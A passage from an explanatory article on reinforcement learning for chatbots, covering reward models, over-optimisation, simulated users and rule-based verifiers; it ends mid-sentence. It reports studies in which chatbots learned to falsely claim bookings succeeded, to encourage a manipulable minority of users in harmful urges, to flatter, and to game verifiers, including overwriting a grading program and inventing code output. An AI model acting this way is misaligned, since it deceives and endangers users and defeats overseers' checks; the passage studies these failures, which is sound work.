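Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems at $k=1$, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems at $k=128$ than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems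 it could solve, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 out of 25. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 during training helped slightly but did not close the gap. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, improved results at every $k$.

The ProRL team claimed instead that long enough training on varied tasks extends what a model can solve. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with ProRL, compared ProRL's models with their starting model, using up to 16,384 attempts per question. Out of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never did, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Luck would change the result on some questions, but luck alone should not produce so many more losses than gains.

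The trained model's lead over the starting model doesn't always last when both get many attempts. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 per cent, but both models solved every question with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, single-attempt accuracy rose from 4 to 28 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model led by 40 per cent to 30. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts tried, so training did extend what the model could solve on some tasks. Most of the 48 gains were outside mathematics.

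Clay and colleagues present their AIME result as a refutation of the selection view, and here I think they claim too much.

A model that solves a problem 3.9 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it could already solve the problem before training. Wherever the starting rate was measured at zero, the dense reward failed too. The experiment does show that a more informative grader can turn a rare success into a common one where training with a pass-or-fail grader stalls.

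The camps also tested different things. Yue and colleagues mostly examined pass-or-fail training on mathematics and code, where the starting models were already strong. ProRL trained a small model for thousands of steps on tasks that included logic puzzles it was bad at. Clay and colleagues trained on one quotation and one problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) appears from its title to argue for a further condition, training on an ordered sequence of tasks. Together, the results suggest that pass-or-fail training mainly makes answers the model could already reach more common, loses some rare ones, and occasionally adds new ones on tasks where the starting model is weak.

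For a chatbot, the distinction between new and existing replies matters less than it may seem. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so a "new" reply can only mean one too rare to turn up in a practical number of samples. Users normally see one reply, not 256. If training raises the probability of the candid answer about the job from 10 to 90 per cent, users will see the chatbot behave very differently, even though training has only selected among existing replies.

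### When something else writes the next message

In Prime Intellect's software, a conversation of several turns runs until it meets a stopping condition set by the builder or reaches a maximum number of turns. If the model is using tools, such as a search function or a booking system, the rollout ends when the model replies without calling one. Daniel and colleagues note that each rollout needs its own copy of anything the tools can change, because thousands may run in parallel.

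The turn limit can shape behaviour in the same way as the length limit. If training conversations end right after the chatbot falsely says it has booked a flight, the grader scores them without the part where the user arrives at the airport and has no ticket.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed early on what can go wrong when a language model plays the user. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed out of the user's sight. The chatbot learned to report success because admitting the error earned poor ratings.

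In another scenario, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as going back to drugs. Most of them rated sound advice well. For 2 per cent, the background text implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the simulator made them like encouragement. The trained model encouraged those users and treated the rest properly. It did so even when the text didn't describe them as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them. Training maximises average reward, and because the user's background is part of the prompt, the model can earn the most by giving each kind of user the replies they reward.

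Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change when only 2 per cent of users were manipulable. Mixing in safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, did little to prevent it. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip instead.

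The conversations had only one or two turns, and all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of real users with such preferences would be enough. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to treat a few users differently, but weaker evidence about how often real feedback would teach it to do so.

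Later work used simulated users to improve conversations. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, started from the complaint that graders who see only the next reply favour immediate answers over useful questions. Their method scores a reply by what it leads to. After the model writes reply $m$ to the conversation so far, $h$, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a particular goal, and the two continue for a few turns. The reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

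$$
\mathrm{MR}(m\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h,m,f)\big],
$$

where $f$ is a simulated continuation and $R^*$ scores the whole conversation. That score adds success at the task to a model judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. It gives each reply its own reward, which eases the problem of dividing one final score among several replies.

In one example, a user wanted a program to split a text file into words. One reply gave code immediately, including several steps the user hadn't asked for, and another asked what the user needed. A judge rating immediate helpfulness preferred the code. The question ranked higher when the next two or three turns were considered, because it led to a program that worked.

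The team trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the best training variant for each task raised similarity to a target document from 35.0 to 38.5, the share of working programs from 11.0 to 14.0 per cent and accuracy in mathematics from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent. The judge's interactivity ratings rose far more, but the training had rewarded interactivity directly. Better evidence comes from a study in which 201 people each wrote a document with one of the assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and spent 10.4 per cent less time than those who used the original.

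The chatbot also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53 per cent of the ambiguous cases, up from 16 per cent, but failed to answer directly in 28 per cent of the clear ones, up from 10 per cent. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. In training, the judge rewarded interactivity and the length penalty was the main deterrent to needless questions, so the balance between those two terms probably determines how often such a chatbot asks questions.

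## Reward models learned from human preferences

Many of the graders described so far check for something definite, such as a film quotation, a correct answer or a working program. Nobody can write a program that recognises a good reply to "I am quitting my job tomorrow", so developers grade such replies with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies.

### From comparisons to a score

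Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, two replies and a record of which reply was preferred. Paid labellers made the choices for InstructGPT, but another language model can make them instead. Sometimes the preferences are inferred from votes cast for other reasons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt and treated the story with more votes as the preferred one.

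The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces one number instead of next-token probabilities. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set it out in *RewardBench 2*, the probability that reply $y_1$ beats reply $y_2$ is

$$
P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.
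$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

$$
\log\!\big(1+e^{-(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))}\big).
$$

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring reply | Loss if people chose it | Loss if people chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
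| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A confident wrong prediction raises the training loss far more than a confident correct one lowers it, so the network learns large gaps between scores only where people choose consistently. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 2 means nothing by itself. The gap measures how consistently people choose, rather than how much they care. If 95 per cent of people prefer the reply without a spelling mistake, the best-fitting gap is about 3, however little the mistake matters.

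Once the network is trained, the developer freezes it and uses its output as $r(x,y)$ in the training objective. A modest majority among labellers can then become a near-universal habit in the chatbot. Suppose that 60 per cent of labellers prefer the flattering reply about the job to the candid one. An accurate reward model would score the flattering reply higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Between those two replies, the policy gets the most reward by giving the flattering one every time, rather than 60 per cent of the time, and only the KL penalty keeps it from doing so.

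### Over-optimisation

A reward model is trained on a particular collection of replies. As the policy changes, its replies look less and less like that collection, and the reward model has to extrapolate when scoring them. It scores some of them too high, and training moves the policy towards those replies. The score therefore keeps rising while the true quality peaks and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) describes the same pattern in ordinary training runs, where the reward climbs steadily while other evaluations peak and then decline. Typical symptoms are long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

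Measuring the effect requires knowing the true quality of many replies at many points in training, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement by replacing the human judges with a model. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they held back a tenth of these for testing. They used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score during training.

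They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training: the model writes $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence in the training objective. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed

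$$
R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),
$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, and each method has its own values.) The curve for best-of-$n$ passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it after looking at results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

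The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. The gain falls back to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so quality peaked later and higher. In a made-up example with $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.30 to 0.25 moves the peak from about $d=10$ to $d=20$ and raises the peak gain from 3.1 to 5.0.

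More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and gained less, but peaked at nearly the same distance.

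Why does quality fall, instead of just levelling off? Gao and colleagues separate two causes. If the proxy were the true score plus independent random noise, picking replies with high proxy scores would partly pick lucky noise. On average, only a fraction

$$
\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}
$$

of each gain in the proxy score would be real. That makes progress slower than it looks, but with well-behaved noise it never reverses it. For the fall, they mainly blame replies outside the range that the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

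The experiment depends on the gold model, which is also its main weakness. The proxies share its architecture, so they may match its judgements more closely than they would match people's. And because the gold model's scores count as the truth by definition, the experiment leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people actually want. A reward model that copied labellers' choices perfectly would still reward flattery if labellers liked it.

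### Whether the pattern still holds

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine a stock of possible replies whose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ random draws from such a curve lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. Since $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different replies, they can reveal only so much about where the best ones are. Moving a limited distance from the starting model imposes a cap of the same form. Together, the two caps give

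$$
\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},
$$

where $K$ is the divergence from the starting model and $p$ is the fraction of all replies that suit a given prompt. Beyond a certain distance, then, only more comparisons can raise the cap, and they raise it slowly. The safe distance grows with the logarithm of $M$, so twice as many comparisons justify only about 0.7 more units of divergence.

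A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels, then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies to new prompts. The highest gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. For that proxy, $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 0.990, so the experiment is stronger evidence for strongly diminishing returns than for the exact curve. The trend held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The study did not train a policy or use human labels, and the authors suggest trying both next.

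Raychev and colleagues trained policies on creative writing with a newer kind of reward model that gives its verdict as text. Their gold model, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with the Reddit votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. They trained smaller models on its labels, then used them to judge pairs of fresh stories during policy training. The update, called online DPO, makes the winning story more probable and the losing one less so. Under one 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's gold rating (an Elo rating, as in chess) rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. With judges of this type, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion one at around step 320, while smaller ones were still improving near the end. A stopping point chosen for a small model may therefore be far too late for a larger one. These results are compatible with the earlier finding about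 policy size, because Gao and colleagues compared policies by distance from the starting model, not by number of steps.

Outputs with high gold ratings could also be obviously repetitive. In the best-rated outputs of one run, 94 per cent of the stories opened with the same line.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also finds this rise and fall across training methods, including reinforcement learning, DPO and selection among finished replies, and notes that it can begin before training has gone through the data once. The size of the effect when human judgement is the standard remains poorly measured, since all three experiments above used a model in place of people.

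### Length, agreement and style

Over-optimisation pushes a chatbot towards the features its reward model overvalues, several of which are well known. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies features that a program can easily count: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold type. Other work adds lists, emojis and agreement with whatever the user says.

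Reward models learn to favour length and agreement partly because of the comparisons they are trained on. Longer answers are often more complete, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that reward models learn to use length as a proxy for completeness. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that if labellers regularly favour replies that begin "Yes, you are correct", agreeing becomes a reliable way to score well. Each comparison records which reply won but not why, so the reward model cannot distinguish a reply that won because it was thorough from one that won because it was long.

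Replacing human labellers with a model doesn't necessarily remove the preference for sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's model Gemma compared replies, guided by the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its chatbot Claude. The researchers then used these comparisons to fit a reward model that scores a reply as a weighted sum of named behaviours. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but sycophancy received a positive weight, which means the labels still favoured it.

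The style a reward model scores highly can depend on which language models wrote the responses in its training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even state-of-the-art reward models respond to phrasing typical of particular model families, and attributes this to a few families dominating the public preference datasets. A policy that already writes in one of these styles gets inflated scores regardless of the quality of its replies, and other policies can raise their scores by imitating it.

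Optimisation then amplifies the preferences in the comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), drawing together earlier experiments, reports that reinforcement learning turns a slight preference for length in the data into a much stronger one. This is to be expected from the 60 per cent example above. It is also easier to make an answer longer than to make it more insightful, so a policy that has run out of easy ways to improve can still collect reward for length.

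Some of the same habits can arise without a reward model. The same paper cites an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning on warmer conversations made five models about 40 per cent more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. A chatbot's sycophancy therefore doesn't prove that its reward model favours sycophancy. To locate the source, a developer would have to test the starting model, the comparisons and the reward model separately.

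### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the winning reply the higher score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy leaves out something that training needs. It counts only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are, and specifically on how far apart they are for replies that the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance,

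$$
\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],
$$

the average squared distance of a reply's score from the policy's mean score on that prompt.

In the job example, the scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.048. A second reward model could score the same replies 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50, and use the rest of its scale for gibberish and for brilliant answers that this chatbot never writes. It ranks the four replies in the same order, so its accuracy is the same, but the variance falls to 0.00012. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$. A variance 400 times smaller therefore makes the lower bound on that time about seven times longer.

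An experiment to test the theory used a strong public reward model as the true reward, and used its labels to train other reward models. The comparisons mixed replies from the policy itself (Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model) with replies from an existing dataset, in varying proportions. The experiment also included an altered version of the true reward that ranked replies in the same order but gave them scores closer together. All scores were put on a common scale before they were compared.

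| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on dataset replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's replies only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on dataset replies only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, poorly separated | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with low variance improved the policy much more slowly than models that ranked a third of the policy's replies wrongly. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one imperfect reward model raised true quality faster than the true reward did, but with longer training on imperfect rewards, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies, and 0.94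 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them deliberately built to be accurate but of little use for training, so the negative correlation with accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general.

Variance in a reward model's scores mostly affects how fast the policy learns, so a correct but weak preference may not change the policy before training stops. High variance does not guarantee quality. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise with it. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy.

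Malik and colleagues reached a compatible result by testing reward models on RewardBench 2, a set of 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished requests from real users. Its six categories include factuality, safety and precise instructions. In most categories the reward model must pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. One category instead contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks that the reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another, because such a preference would teach the chatbot to give the same answer each time. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor.

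Malik and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark scores predicted how well reward models worked in practice. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 replies, their scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the replies they picked. The team also trained the same chatbot by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. Very low-scoring ones gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same final performance, provided that the reward model and the chatbot came from the same line of models. When the reward model was built from a different starting model, performance dropped sharply, even with some of the top scorers. Performance also suffered when the prompts used to train the reward model didn't match those used in reinforcement learning.

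Choosing the best reply from a fixed set differs from reinforcement learning because it depends only on how the reward model ranks the replies. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this choice. Reinforcement learning also requires scores that are far enough apart, and it keeps moving the policy towards replies that no benchmark contains. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

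The story-writing experiment also showed a mismatch between a judge's accuracy and the gold ratings of the policies it trained. Judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate at every size than judges that answered at once, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained by the quick judges reached higher gold ratings. One reasoning judge was also more effective for training policies at 79.2 per cent accuracy than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3 per cent. The gold model answers without reasoning, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges that do the same. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best stories, it chose those from the quick judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. It is still unknown whether readers would prefer those stories.

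### Remedies and their results

One precaution is to train several reward models and combine their scores in an ensemble, since a reply that exploits an error in one may still get a low score from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports a benefit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that they worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when only the fine-tuning differed. Some forms of reward hacking survived because all the members made similar mistakes. Shared mistakes are hard to avoid when the members learn from the same comparisons. If labellers liked long answers, for example, every member will have learned to score them highly. Running several large networks also takes a lot of computation, and *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that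 need less, such as one shared network with several output layers, or an average of the weights of several reward models.

Collecting fresh comparisons attacks the problem nearer its source. After some training, labellers compare replies from the current policy, and the developer trains a new reward model that covers the new territory. Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve. If the policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, the final gold score should rise by

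$$
\beta\,d\,\log k
$$

compared with a single round. Three rounds would add $1.1\,\beta d$, and seven more would add only another $1.2\,\beta d$. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tried the procedure, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust variant, at the cost of some flexibility. Fresh comparisons also do nothing about labellers' own tastes, since the same people will go on choosing the longer or more agreeable reply.

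Length corrections target a reward model's preference for longer answers, but they can overshoot, because the longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods, one that balances the lengths in the data and one that gives length a separate output so that it can be removed from the score. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people prefer the longer reply. The paper's central claim is that correcting one bias redirects the optimisation towards others, so a developer who measures only length may conclude that a correction worked when the chatbot has switched to using bold type and flattery instead.

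The weighted sum in *From Constitutions to Control* allows a more precise intervention, because sycophancy has its own weight, which the researchers could turn into a penalty. As they increased the penalty, the trained system's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. They also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours could never have a negative weight or undesirable ones a positive weight, so the comparisons determined only the size of each weight. An ordinary reward model has no separate weight for sycophancy to adjust, since its tendency to reward agreement is spread through the whole network.

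## Rule-based verifiers

A rule-based verifier, unlike a reward model, is an ordinary program, so a developer can see exactly what it rewards. It takes little compute to run, and it won't score a reply higher for being long or flattering unless someone has written a rule that does so. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### How a program grades a reply

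For a mathematics problem, the prompt usually tells the model to put its final answer in a marked box. The program extracts the contents of the box, removes stray spaces and similar formatting, and compares the result with a stored answer. Comparing is the hard part because the same number can be written in different ways, such as 12/36 and 1/3. One design checks first for identical text, then for numbers that agree within a small tolerance, and finally for algebraic equality, using a symbolic mathematics package.

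*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning. The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites. For the default setting of Math-Verify, a widely used checker, 93 per cent of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Another checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the true answer was 10,000 or more, because its tolerance was a fixed proportion of the answer. Models don't write all these variants equally often, so these percentages are not error rates in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on real replies to MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones.

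To grade code, the system runs the model's program against a set of tests. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used short Python exercises with three tests each and set the reward to the share of tests passed. A format check gave −0.25 to any reply without a properly marked block of code. Tests often err in the opposite direction from answer checkers, by accepting programs that fail on untested inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that, in a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5 per cent of the tasks.

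Instructions such as "under 100 words" or "no commas" are even easier to check, because the program only has to count words or search for a comma. Before training, Weng and colleagues had a language model pick out the explicit constraints in each prompt and turn them into small programs, each returning 1 or 0. A reply's score was the share of these checks it passed. They did this only for surface requirements, such as length, format and required or forbidden words, and left everything about meaning to a model judge.

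A program can verify a sum, a working function or a word limit, but it can't check whether advice is sound or an explanation suits a beginner. If the user in the job example had asked for an answer in under 100 words with no commas, all four replies would pass, including the flattering one, so the check would teach the model nothing about flattery. Even in mathematics, a program normally checks only the final answer, so a right answer reached through bad reasoning gets the full reward.

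### Random errors

Suppose a verifier passes wrong replies at rate $a$ and fails right ones at rate $b$. A wrong reply then earns $a$ on average and a right one earns $1-b$, so the expected gap between them is

$$
(1-b)-a = 1-a-b.
$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, wrong replies average 0.1 and right ones 0.8, a gap of 0.7 instead of 1. If the model is right with probability $p$, its average reward is $a+(1-a-b)p$. Subtracting that average gives the expected advantages:

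$$
\text{right: } (1-a-b)(1-p),\qquad \text{wrong: } -(1-a-b)\,p.
$$

Both are 0.7 times what a perfect verifier would give, so on average the update still points in the right direction. When $a+b$ equals 1, the signal disappears, and when it exceeds 1, training favours wrong answers. Dividing by the spread of rewards in the group, as many systems do, changes the size of the update but not its average direction.

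A smaller gap mainly slows learning, but it also makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. When the true reward is multiplied by 0.7, a penalty coefficient of $\beta$ gives the same optimal policy as the full reward with a coefficient of $\beta/0.7$, which is about 1.4 times as large. This helps explain why, as Gupta and Joshi report, random errors can lower final accuracy when training includes a KL penalty.

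Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same factor and propose undoing it by replacing each reward $r$ with $(r-a)/(1-a-b)$. In the example, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail −0.14, so the reward averages 1 for right replies and 0 for wrong ones. They trained models on mathematics, deliberately adding verifier errors at these rates. This correction, and another that needs only $b$, beat uncorrected training and came close to training on clean rewards. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, regard such a correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

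Plesner and colleagues tested a range of error rates on the Python exercises by reversing every test result for a random share of the groups of replies. Qwen3-8B scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 late in training with clean rewards. With up to 20 per cent of groups reversed, the late score stayed within 1 point of that. It was 2 points lower at 30 per cent and substantially lower at 40 per cent. These estimates are rough because there were only 90 test problems. At the 20 per cent error rate, the 95 per cent interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better than with clean rewards.

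They also compared ways of spreading the errors, all at a rate of 10 per cent.

| Results reversed together | Best score, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| None (clean rewards) | 0.900 |
| One test, for every reply in the group | 0.893 |
| All tests, for every reply in the group | 0.891 |
| All tests, for a single reply | 0.864 |
| One test, for a single reply | 0.854 |

Reversing the scores of a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to one group in ten, that group pushes the model the wrong way and the other nine still push it the right way. Errors in single replies distort comparisons in more groups, because if each reply has a 10 per cent chance of a reversed score, 57 per cent of groups of eight will contain at least one. Most of these settings were run only twice, but a second model, GLM4-9B, showed the same ordering between group errors and single-reply errors.

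Models also differ in how well they tolerate reward errors. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed for 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they were reversed for 30 per cent. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Since Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even on random rewards, this reliance on Qwen may make training look more tolerant of errors than it is.

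### Errors the model can learn to trigger

The derivation treats $a$ and $b$ as fixed, which holds only if the errors have nothing to do with how a reply is written. Suppose a verifier passes every reply containing a certain word, and 1 per cent of wrong replies contain it at the start of training. Then $a=0.01$ and $b=0$, and the gap of 0.99 looks almost perfect. But a wrong reply with the word gets the same reward as a right one. If the model samples such replies often enough, training makes the word more common, and $a$ rises towards 1 until all replies score the same and learning stops.

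Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of verifier errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose the difficulty so that their models started at about 20 per cent accuracy and reached about 90 per cent with a correct verifier. Moderate random errors delayed training but had little effect on the final result. Passing every reply that contained a particular word did far more damage. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the results, accuracy reached 85.6 per cent with the correct verifier, but levelled off at 64.3 per cent when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6 per cent when it was "python".

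The two words had different effects because the model learned a whole way of answering along with each. After "Certainly!" it still worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python" it wrote code that nothing executed and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this association by averaging the advantages that a correct verifier would have given to all the replies containing a trigger. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, while those with a positive average tended to produce a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average usually died out.

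The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. One verifier accepted any answer within a fixed percentage of the correct one, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly all wrong answers. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse.

Marking correct answers wrong did less harm to accuracy, but it could still change how the model wrote. When the verifier marked every English reply wrong, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its replies. Both models then improved at maths, but later than usual. An accuracy chart would show this delay but not that the models had stopped answering in normal English.

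Cai and colleagues found greater harm when they made a verifier's errors depend on the answer's format. The verifier passed 20 per cent of wrong answers, and failed 5 per cent of right answers in standard formats and 45 per cent in others. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers it passed was 0.75 for standard formats and 0.35 for others. Both gaps were positive, yet uncorrected training lowered a small Qwen model's average on six mathematics tests from 20.3 to 17.6. Training with one of their two corrections raised it to 31.2, and with the other to 31.9. The corrected runs also dropped the usual normalisation within groups, which may account for part of the difference.

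Models exploit real verifiers too. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where models had to find a general rule, but the verifier only checked whether the answer labelled the examples correctly. On up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule. In another experiment, the model could overwrite the program that graded its code. It ended up cheating in 99.9 per cent of attempts and solving 1.2 per cent of the problems.

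Many errors are harmless, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) examined training on Python exercises whose tests let some wrong programs through. It found that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely affected accuracy on new problems, and that the model did not learn to exploit them over 800 steps. A developer therefore needs to know which replies a verifier gets wrong, as well as how many, and has to keep checking as the model changes. Using a better verifier occasionally also helps. In the arithmetic experiments, with the correct verifier at every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was mostly just delayed, but preventing a collapse required the correct verifier at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

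### Rewarding a guess

A verifier that makes no errors can still teach a model bad habits through its scoring rule. Most verifiers give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" then scores the same as a wrong answer, perhaps unintentionally, because the program finds no matching answer in the box. If the model's answer would be right with probability $c$, answering scores $c$ on average and admitting ignorance scores 0, so guessing has the higher average score whenever $c$ is above 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that chatbots produce plausible falsehoods because training and evaluation reward such guessing. They want the scoring of the main benchmarks changed, since developers optimise their models to do well on them.

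Suppose a wrong answer costs $k$ and "I don't know" still earns 0. Answering now pays only if

$$
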